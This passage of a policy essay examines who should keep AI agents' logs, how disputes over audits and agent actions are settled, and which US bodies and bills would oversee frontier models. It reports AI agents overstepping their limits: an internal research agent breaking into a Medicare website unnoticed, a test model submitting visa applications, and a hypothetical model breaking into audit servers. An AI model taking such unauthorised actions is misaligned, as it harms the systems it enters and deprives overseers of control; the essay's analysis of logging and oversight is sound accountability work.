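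| Keeper | Conflict of interest | Privacy cost | If it goes bankrupt | If someone sues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The log may show that its model was at fault | It can see into many customers' affairs at once | The records may go to a buyer, or nobody may pay to store them | It has to produce evidence against itself |
| Business using the system | The log may show that it gave careless instructions | Small, since it usually holds the data already | A liquidator takes control and may close the account | It may lack the developer's half of the story |
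| Cloud provider | It wants to keep both as customers, and may own part of the developer | One more company holds the data, though customers can encrypt it | Customers may have only weeks to move their records | A court can order it to hand over what it can read |
| Independent log operator | It may depend on fees from the companies it records | Small if it holds only fingerprints | Its tree is lost unless others have copies | It can prove that an entry is unchanged but can't supply the contents |
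| Regulator | The log may show that it ignored a warning | The state can look into private conversations | Very unlikely, though politicians can cut its budget | It may claim official secrecy |

Courts, as well as the keeper, can reduce users' privacy. In May 2025 a US judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until late September. The newspaper needed evidence, but most of the affected users had nothing to do with the case.

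Bankruptcy can transfer records to a company that nobody chose to keep them. When the genetic testing firm 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale. Marlow's customers could reduce this risk with a contract that requires a second, encrypted copy elsewhere and specifies who gets the key if Marlow fails.

Regulators have less to gain than a developer does from hiding the developer's mistakes, but they sometimes have their own to hide. The Medicare documents show that Australian government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

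Marlow and the retailer should each keep full records of their own part, because each needs those records anyway and can check the other's. An independent operator should hold the roots, so that neither can rewrite its log after an accident. A regulator needs a legal right to see particular records quickly, but it doesn't need to store everyone's conversations in advance.

### What European law requires

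The EU's AI Act divides the work similarly. Article 12 requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people spot risks and significant changes to the systems, monitor them after release, and oversee their everyday use.

Article 12 is specific about what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. *EU AI Act* (2025), by VDE, a German engineering association that sells advice on the subject, lists what those logs need: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Nothing in Article 12 would specifically require the authority field for the retailer's agent.

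Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, usually the developer, and the business using the system to each keep the logs under its control. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Limiting the duty to logs under each party's control is sensible, because neither can keep records it doesn't have. But the developer and its customer may each assume that the other is keeping the log, so their contract should specify who keeps it.

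Six months is a short time to keep logs when problems take a long time to surface. In October OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests from as far back as November 2025. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have had none from before April.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before that date. The National Law Review reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring and credit, to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the postponement covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act, which contain all three articles.

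Even if the articles had been in force, they probably would not have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare website. It was an internal research model, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

#### The two draft standards

Two standards are meant to fill in the details. A working group of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, is drafting the international one, ISO/IEC 24970. An earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open for voting from November 2025 to February 2026 and lists the American standards institute, ANSI, as the committee's secretariat. The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, comes from JTC 21 and refers to the international text.

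*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 was at the stage where national bodies comment and vote. DIN, the German standards body, still lists the international standard as a project (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026). ISO and its European counterpart divide the work under a 1991 agreement meant to prevent duplication. ISO supplies the technical content, and the European standard links it to the Act, so a company that follows the European standard can be presumed to comply.

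Few of the individual drafters are easy to identify from public pages. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* names two experts involved in the work: James Davenport from Britain as a convenor and Marzia Bolpagni from Italy as a chair.

According to VDE, the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls for log entries during normal operation, when automatic checks run, and when a person steps in. It also calls for details of errors, including whether the system retried, fell back on another method or alerted someone. An annex gives a sample format, but the draft doesn't prescribe a single one, so investigators may find it hard to combine logs from two companies.

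The draft lets each organisation decide who can read, write or delete its logs, and calls for secure storage and backups. These controls protect against outsiders and careless staff, but much less against the organisation itself, because it grants the permissions. A regulator worried about that could also require the keeper to send its roots to an outside party.

### Certificate Transparency

The web has had such a system for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to the site's domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browsers accept certificates from many authorities. Almost any authority could issue a certificate for any site, and before 2013 the site's owner had no reliable way to find out.

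In the summer of 2011 an intruder got into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used a false Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion in July and cancelled the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and didn't tell the public. An Iranian user reported the problem in late August after Google's Chrome browser showed him a warning, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks. The company had stored its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and investigators found signs of tampering.

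#### How browsers compelled adoption

Google engineers responded by designing public logs, and published the design in 2013. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt that commits its operator to adding the certificate to a public Merkle tree, usually within 24 hours. Anyone can search the logs for certificates issued in their site's name. Google ran the first log, and other operators now include Cloudflare and the certificate authorities DigiCert and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit.

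Authorities had little reason to expose their own mistakes, so Google used Chrome to make them take part. From 2015, Chrome withheld a special mark of trust from the most expensive class of certificate unless it came with receipts. For all certificates issued after April 2018, Chrome showed a warning page instead of the site if the receipts were missing. More than half of web browsing went through Chrome by then, so no authority could sell a certificate that produced a warning there. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox in 2025.

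#### What the logs caught

In September 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec said they were tests and counted 23. Google found more within minutes by searching the logs, and Symantec's count rose to 164 for existing sites and 2,458 for names nobody had registered. After outsiders found further problems in 2017, Google announced that Chrome would phase out trust in Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

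A public log works only if somebody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare runs, without Cloudflare's permission. They appeared in the logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025. Cloudflare runs logs itself and sells alerts about new certificates, and it admitted that it had failed to act on its own. (Chrome, Firefox and Safari never trusted Fina, which limited the danger.)

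The logs are also fragile, which is useful because outsiders can detect even a small error. In 2021 a single bit flipped in one of DigiCert's logs, probably because of a hardware fault. The published root no longer matched the entries, outsiders noticed, and the log had to stop accepting new certificates.

#### The power browser makers kept

Browser makers decide which logs count and which certificate authorities to trust. Google designed the system, makes Chrome, runs logs and owns a certificate authority. Until 2022, Chrome required at least one receipt from a Google log. Google has sometimes applied its rules to itself. When one of its logs added certificates too late in 2016, Chrome stopped accepting new receipts from it. But authorities that disagree with a browser maker can do little except argue in public. In 2024, after Entrust had repeatedly failed to follow the rules, Google announced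 that Chrome would stop trusting its new certificates, and Entrust sold its certificate business within a year.

In 2024 the EU limited browsers' power to reject website certificates by requiring them to recognise those from providers that its governments supervise, with an exception for security problems. Many security researchers had objected that this could protect a bad certificate authority. Their objection was reasonable, since DigiNotar also had its government's approval.

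#### What would carry over to AI

Certificates are public documents, so publishing them reveals little private information beyond the names of some internal sites. An AI agent's records, however, may contain medical questions or trade secrets. A developer could publish only their fingerprints, but then outsiders couldn't spot a suspicious entry the way Google did with Symantec's.

A limited index could restore part of that. Developers could give an independent operator a record of every outside website their internal agents contact, and when. A site's owner could look up the entries for that site after proving control of it, but couldn't see entries for other sites. With such an index, Services Australia could have learned in June that an OpenAI agent had visited, though not that it had broken in. Popular sites would get far too many harmless results, so the index would help most with obscure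 government portals and company servers that no agent should be contacting.

Someone would also have to do what the browser does and refuse anything that lacks a log's receipt. A bank could refuse payments from the retailer's agent unless they came with receipts, and if the largest banks did so, Marlow would have to supply them. This wouldn't stop an agent that gets in through a security flaw, because it never asks the site's permission. For research agents, the check has to be at the developer's own connection to the internet, where a gateway could block any request that it hadn't first recorded. Only the developer can install that gateway, but an outside auditor can test it by trying to get an unrecorded request through.

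## Who settles disputes

An auditor that gets an unrecorded request past Marlow's gateway will report a failure. Marlow may reply that the auditor used an account with permissions that no research agent has. The logs can show which account sent the request, but someone has to decide whether the finding stands and whether Marlow can release its model in the meantime.

### Four kinds of dispute

A procedure for settling disputes has five steps. One side gives notice of its objection, both sides produce evidence, someone decides, the decision leads to a remedy, and the loser may get an appeal.

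Suppose Marlow disputes an audit finding. The auditor tested the model on 181 servers and allowed up to four successes, as in the larger test described earlier, but the model got into six. Marlow gives notice that two of those six servers had no lock, so the model didn't have to break in. A referee who knows the field could check the servers' settings in a day. If Marlow is right, removing both servers leaves four successes in 179 attempts, which is two attempts too few to support the 5% claim. The referee would therefore need the power to order two new trials, because upholding the finding and overturning it would both be wrong.

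If Marlow objected instead that ten attempts per server was too many, it would be complaining about the standard. The referee should send that complaint to whoever wrote the standard, or developers will use every audit to renegotiate it.

Both sides also need a rule on whether Marlow can release the model during the dispute. If it can, it gains by dragging the dispute out, but if it can't, it could lose weeks of sales to an auditor's mistake. A deadline of, say, ten days for the referee would limit the damage in both cases.

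| Dispute | Notice | Evidence | Who decides now | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An audit finding | Developer comments on the draft | Test records and a saved copy of the model | Nobody, unless the contract names someone | A correction or a new test | None, unless the contract provides one |
| A compute count in the EU | Commission questions the developer's figure | Counts from the model and the hardware, logs, cloud bills | The Commission | Legal duties, and possibly a fine | The EU's General Court, then the Court of Justice on points of law |
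| A contract for compute, or its settlement price | One side writes to the other, or to the exchange | Delivery records, or the prices behind the index | An arbitrator or court; the exchange for a futures price | Money | Very limited after arbitration |
| What an agent did for someone | Customer tells the shop or the bank | The customer's instructions and the agent's log | The bank, then the card network; or a court | A refund or damages | Depends on the payment method |

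In a dispute over a compute count, the Commission accuses the developer and makes the first decision, so the developer needs a court that can overrule the Commission. In disputes involving agents, speed often matters most. When the furniture retailer's agent pays £4,200 to a thief, the retailer has to warn its bank within hours, long before anyone knows who was at fault.

A disputed settlement price affects many people who never complained. If the publisher's index is wrong by 5 cents, Marlow's 8,548 futures contracts pay about $312,000 too much or too little, and everyone else's contracts are off by the same amount each. An arbitrator can't sensibly correct the price for Marlow alone.

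### METR and Anthropic

In 2026 METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's scaling policy sets a threshold for this acceleration, which Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. For the threshold to be met, the company must observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration. Doubling each researcher's productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress and might not be enough.

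Anthropic sets the threshold and decides whether it has reached it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. In May, METR (2026) criticised the previous report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that gave little evidence about overall risk.

According to the public version of the August report, AI had sped up Anthropic's work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible.

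#### What METR saw

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa, did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves.

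METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, and alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

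On the same day, 5 November, METR published a separate assessment of what Anthropic had said in August. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

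METR had the better argument about the wording. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is consistent with 1.97 but also with 1.3, and Anthropic knew which was closer to its own estimate. It is much harder to say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the uncertainty in every estimate is far larger than the 0.03 between 1.97 and 2.

#### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic said it removed the information because it was confidential and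 could help other AI developers move faster.

METR had published another review two weeks earlier under formal terms that look worse. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so Anthropic probably had less to protect. In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It kept the authority to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

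#### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also had to describe the threshold in its S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. In the first version, on 26 October, the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, said the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But a forecast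 about future models doesn't answer METR's question about July.

No one had the authority to settle the question. METR could publish its opinion but couldn't order Anthropic to correct the August report. Securities regulators can punish a company for misleading investors, but nobody has asked them to rule on the speed of AI research, and they would be badly equipped to do so.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, but said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz (2026) backed a call for Congress to subpoena the company in *AI R&D Is Accelerating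 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a good reason to keep the evidence out of a public report. If the details would speed up other developers, publishing them could make everyone less safe. But that risk is a much weaker reason to withhold them from someone who would read them in private and settle the dispute, as courts often do with trade secrets. Two experts employed by neither side could have read the private report and published their answer on whether the public version described the evidence fairly, while keeping the figures sealed.

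### How other fields decide

#### Courts that review a regulator

A developer that the Commission fines under the AI Act can go to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The courts are independent of both sides and publish their reasons, but they are slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009 for abusing its market position, and the Court of Justice did not confirm the cancellation of that fine until October 2024. An AI model stays at the frontier for about a year, so the courts will rarely decide in time for the model in dispute, though their rulings can make a regulator more careful in the next case.

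#### Arbitration

In commercial arbitration, the parties agree to let a private judge decide, and they share the cost. They can pick someone who understands data centres. More than 170 countries have agreed to enforce international arbitration rulings, and courts overturn those rulings only on narrow grounds such as bias. Arbitration would work well if a cloud company had promised Marlow 20,000 chips in March and delivered 15,000. But it is usually confidential, which makes it a bad way to settle a dispute over a safety finding, because the public might never learn who was right.

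The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes argued entirely on documents. Both sides must agree to use it. The software summarises their claims, lets them correct the summary and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before issuing it. Disputes over late chip deliveries resemble disputes over late building work, so compute contracts would be a natural next use. But if one party had built the model that the software ran on, the other would have good reason to refuse to use it.

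#### Committees of traders

Credit default swaps are contracts that pay out when a borrower fails to repay its debts. Thousands of them can depend on the same borrower, so it would be chaotic if separate arbitrators disagreed about whether it had defaulted. Since 2009, determinations committees set up under the rules of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) have decided this question for the whole market.

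A full committee has fifteen voting members, ten from dealers and five from investment firms, and most important decisions need twelve votes. If a vote falls short, the question goes to three outside reviewers. In March 2012 a committee ruled that Greece's debt restructuring had not triggered the contracts. Eight days later, after Greece had forced reluctant bondholders to accept the deal, the committee ruled unanimously that it had. Sellers of the contracts paid out about $2.5 billion.

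Committee members may rule on contracts that their own firms hold. The rules reduce this risk, because four members who all stood to gain could block a decision but couldn't impose their own. A committee for compute prices could adopt the same large-majority requirement and outside review. It should also exclude firms with large positions, although that might leave few members who know what chips really cost.

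#### Domain names

Since 1999, trademark owners have had a quick way to challenge people who register website addresses resembling their brands. An owner must prove that the address is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith. The owner chooses a dispute provider approved by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, and usually pays the fee. The address holder has 20 days to reply. A panel can cancel the registration or transfer it to the owner, and the holder can stop this by going to court within ten working days.

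Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, examined more than 3,000 of these cases in *Fair.com?* (2001). Owners won about 82% of cases at the World Intellectual Property Organization and 83% at the National Arbitration Forum, but only 63% at a smaller provider, eResolution. They took about nine in ten of their cases to the two providers where they won more often.

Geist also found that owners won 83% of cases before a single panellist and 60% before a panel of three. The provider alone picks a single panellist, while the parties help choose a panel of three. At the National Arbitration Forum, six people decided 53% of the single-panellist cases, and owners won 94% of those.

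The International Trademark Association, which represents trademark owners, objected that Geist hadn't properly allowed for cases in which the address holder never replied. This is a serious objection. Suppose owners win 93% of undefended cases and 60% of defended ones, whoever is deciding. If 70% of single-panellist cases are undefended, owners will win

0.7 × 93% + 0.3 × 60% = 83%

of them. If every case before a panel of three is defended, they will win 60% of those. These invented figures reproduce Geist's gap without any bias.

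Geist stood by his conclusion in a 2002 update that took undefended cases into account. His strongest evidence that providers influenced results is that six people received so much of the work, which undefended cases don't explain. eResolution stopped taking cases in late 2001. A provider where complainants win less often will struggle to attract them, whether or not its panellists are fairer. Referees for AI audits would have the same problem if developers could choose among them.

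#### Challenge inspections

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The executive council of the treaty's organisation can stop a frivolous or abusive request only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours. The inspected state must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The state may cover equipment and remove secret papers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying. The council then considers the inspectors' report.

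In the treaty's first 28 years, no state asked for such an inspection. Asking is risky because the accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The United States and China would face the same difficulty if they agreed to limit training runs. They could make inspections less accusatory by holding some every year, whether or not anyone suspected a violation.

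#### Who can start a case

| System | Who appoints the decision-maker | Who pays | Are reasons public? | Can outsiders bring a case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU courts | Governments of member states | The public; the loser usually pays the winner's legal costs | Yes | Only if the decision affects them directly and individually |
| Arbitration | The parties, or an institution they choose | The parties | Usually not | No |
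| ISDA committees | Committee rules, mostly from the largest firms | Market participants | Votes are; full reasons often aren't | Other traders can raise a question |
| Domain names | The provider, or the provider and parties for a panel of three | Usually the trademark owner | Yes | No, only a trademark owner |
| Challenge inspections | The organisation's head picks the inspectors; member states elect the council | Member states | Member states see the report | Any member state, but no company or citizen |

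The last column matters most for AI audits. If an auditor is lenient because it wants next year's contract, neither it nor the developer will complain, so a procedure open only to the two of them would miss the worst cases. Customers, researchers and rival developers should therefore be able to challenge a published finding.

Companies could abuse the right to challenge a model by using it to delay their rivals. A referee could reject weak complaints within a few days, and a model that had passed its audit could stay on sale unless the referee found an urgent danger. A deposit that complainants lose only if their challenge is frivolous would also help, as long as a university researcher could afford it.

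### When an agent buys the wrong thing

Most disputes over agents' purchases will be too small for any of these procedures. Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy size 10 running shoes for less than $100, and it buys a $90 pair in size 9. The customer can ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the payment. The shop can contest this through its own bank, and if the banks can't agree, the card network decides.

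American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. But use is unauthorised only when whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the customer did authorise the agent to buy shoes. The customer can't easily claim that the shop sent the wrong goods either, because it sent what the agent ordered.

Card networks and AI companies have concentrated on proving who authorised what. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both introduced systems that give an agent its own payment credentials, with limits the customer sets. That September, Google announced a protocol in which customers sign digital "mandates" that record their instructions or approve a particular basket. The same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT, under which the shop remains the seller and handles returns. In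 March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a system developed with Google that links a customer's instructions to the resulting purchase.

A signed instruction for size 10 would show that the agent made the mistake, while one for just "running shoes under $100" would show that the customer had left out the size. Banks haven't had evidence this good before, but the designs still leave the decision to the ordinary card process. That process moves money between the customer's bank and the shop's bank, and the company that built the agent isn't a party to it, so either the customer or the shop bears the loss even when the evidence proves the agent was at fault.

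In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because the airline's chatbot had given him wrong information about a discount. But the chatbot belonged to the airline he was suing. The shoe buyer would have to bring a separate claim against the agent's developer, which few people would do for $90.

Developers could instead promise refunds when a purchase doesn't match the signed instruction. If an agent made 10 million purchases a year at an average of $90 and got 1% of them wrong, refunds would cost its developer up to $9 million a year. The developer would then have a good reason to make the agent check details such as size before buying.

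## Which public bodies would oversee the system

A shopper, a shop and two banks can settle a dispute over a $90 pair of shoes without the government. But if an auditor finds that Marlow's research agents can reach the internet without leaving a record, and Marlow ignores the report, a public body needs the legal authority to make Marlow fix the fault or switch the agents off. Public bodies also have to deal with an auditor that passes every client, or an index publisher that won't reveal whose prices it uses.

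In the United States, several public bodies have part of this authority:

| Who needs supervising | Closest public body | What it can do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-writers | CAISI and NIST | Publish guidance and test models by agreement | Power to set a binding pass mark |
| Auditors | State agencies | California will register AI auditors; Illinois can enforce its audit requirement from 2028 | A federal licence |
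| Index publishers | CFTC | Supervise exchanges and punish manipulation | A licence for the publisher |
| Log keepers | State officials who receive incident reports | Penalise large developers that don't report | A general rule on what logs must contain |

One agency needn't do all of this. The CFTC already knows how traders manipulate prices, which a new AI office would take years to learn. But the two should share records. If cloud providers had to report large deals to the CFTC, the AI office could check the compute Marlow declared against the 6.24 million chip-hours it rented.

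### The powers an overseer needs

An overseer needs the power to license auditors and to revoke their licences, because revocation is a threat even to a small firm that could never pay a large fine.

A public body overseeing the system also needs a right to see evidence. With that right, such a body could have settled the dispute between METR and Anthropic without publishing the redacted figures.

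Publishing a finding can help even when officials punish nobody. A hospital choosing between two AI agents can avoid the one that failed its audit, and an insurer can charge more to cover that agent. The overseer must therefore be able to publish over a developer's objections, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The power to stop a model is the hardest to design. Officials may have to act within hours, on evidence they haven't fully checked, against a product that millions of people use. They could also stop a model just to punish a company they dislike. Requiring a written reason, an expiry date and a quick hearing before a judge makes abuse harder.

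This power is of little use unless officials can see what is happening. Nobody could have ordered OpenAI to stop the agent that broke into the Medicare website, because the company itself hadn't noticed.

### Staff, money and independence

In June, OpenAI published a blueprint that would have CAISI check models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that CAISI's capacity limits how strong such a check can be.

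An agency that hires only enough testers for its average workload can fall behind when several models arrive together. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and each review takes eight people four weeks. The agency then needs 960 person-weeks of work a year, or about 22 testers working 44 weeks each. But 22 testers can staff only two full reviews at once. If three developers finish models in the same week, one of them has to wait a month, and its executives will press officials to cut a review short.

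Fees from developers could pay for more staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Such fees create much less conflict of interest than the developer-pays model, because a power company can't withhold the fee or hire a different commission. Congress still has to approve the budget, though, so a hostile Congress could underfund the agency.

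An overseer also needs some independence from officials whose job is to promote the industry. America's Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split those jobs in 1974. All three of the main AI bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business. Putting it there would save time because the department already houses CAISI, but the regulator should have its own budget and a head with a fixed term.

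### What the White House does without a new law

The Trump administration has already restricted frontier models. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, before launching it widely in July.

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). The Center is a liberal think tank with little sympathy for President Trump, but OpenAI's own announcement supports its account. A developer that has just seen the government take a rival's models off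 the market will treat a request almost as an order.

The executive order of 2 June explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Export controls rest on a statute, but Congress wrote it mainly to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad, and exempted most decisions under it from the usual court review.

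The administration's voluntary framework for testing models was still secret in mid-October. Conner, who also wrote the Center's article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who can read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. The framework depends on developers' cooperation, so it was never likely to reach Chinese companies.

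#### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models.

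In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) reports that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, and one of them is building a system for reporting incidents. They discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

On 3 December the task force set dates for the six companies that signed the White House accord. Besides hiring auditors, each must form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

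These dates make delay easier to spot. But "minimum internal standards" can mean something different at each company, and the task force has no statutory power to reject weak ones. An intelligence chief can read classified evidence about threats, but intelligence agencies rarely publish their findings.

### Three bills in Congress

As of early December, three serious bills on frontier AI were pending in Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

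| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, in draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | IVOs | IVOs | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block it |

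#### The FRONTIER Act's missing office

The July text of the FRONTIER Act assigns most of the work to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Critics object that the bill barely creates the office. The U.S. House of Representatives text creates it in one line of its definitions. That line lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary, while Commerce's other under secretaries need Senate approval.

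This official would have 180 days to write rules for developers' safety frameworks, for IVO licensing and for deciding which changes to a model or framework are large enough to matter. The official would also receive incident reports and could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, even if dangerous models came to need less compute.

The July text gives the office no budget or special hiring power. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. At an assumed $400,000 per employee, including equipment and overheads, $100 million would support 250 people. The July text doesn't mention CAISI, but in June a House committee advanced a separate bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced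 by House Science*, 2026). Representative Obernolte sponsored both bills. If both passed, Commerce would have two AI offices with overlapping jobs.

#### How an emergency order would work

The July text gives the Commerce Secretary, rather than the Under Secretary, the power to stop a model. Rep. Trahan's office describes the procedure. If Marlow's IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary determination, but must normally give Marlow notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

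Marlow could ask for a quick administrative hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. The procedure would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could no longer use export controls for that purpose. Developers would have far better protection against abuse than they have now.

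The order is only for catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable and material risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. An agent that strays into a government website probably wouldn't qualify, even if it had done so ten times.

A developer that disobeyed could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. If Marlow earned $20 billion a year and half of that came from the model in question, switching the model off would cost it about $27 million a day, more than the maximum penalty. But wilful violations would be crimes, which would worry executives much more.

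#### Approval before release

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the administration already does. If officials did nothing, the model could not be released, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could. A regulator with too few staff would therefore delay every developer under the MONITOR Act, but would let dangerous models through under the FRONTIER Act.

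Approval suits products that can do great harm as soon as they are released, including models that people can download and keep. It works poorly for small updates because a developer may make dozens a year. The regulator could approve a range of changes in advance and review only changes outside that range.

A rule about public release also does nothing about internal agents, such as the one that broke into the Medicare website.

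#### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models both before developers use them internally and before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes civil penalties, emergency powers and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

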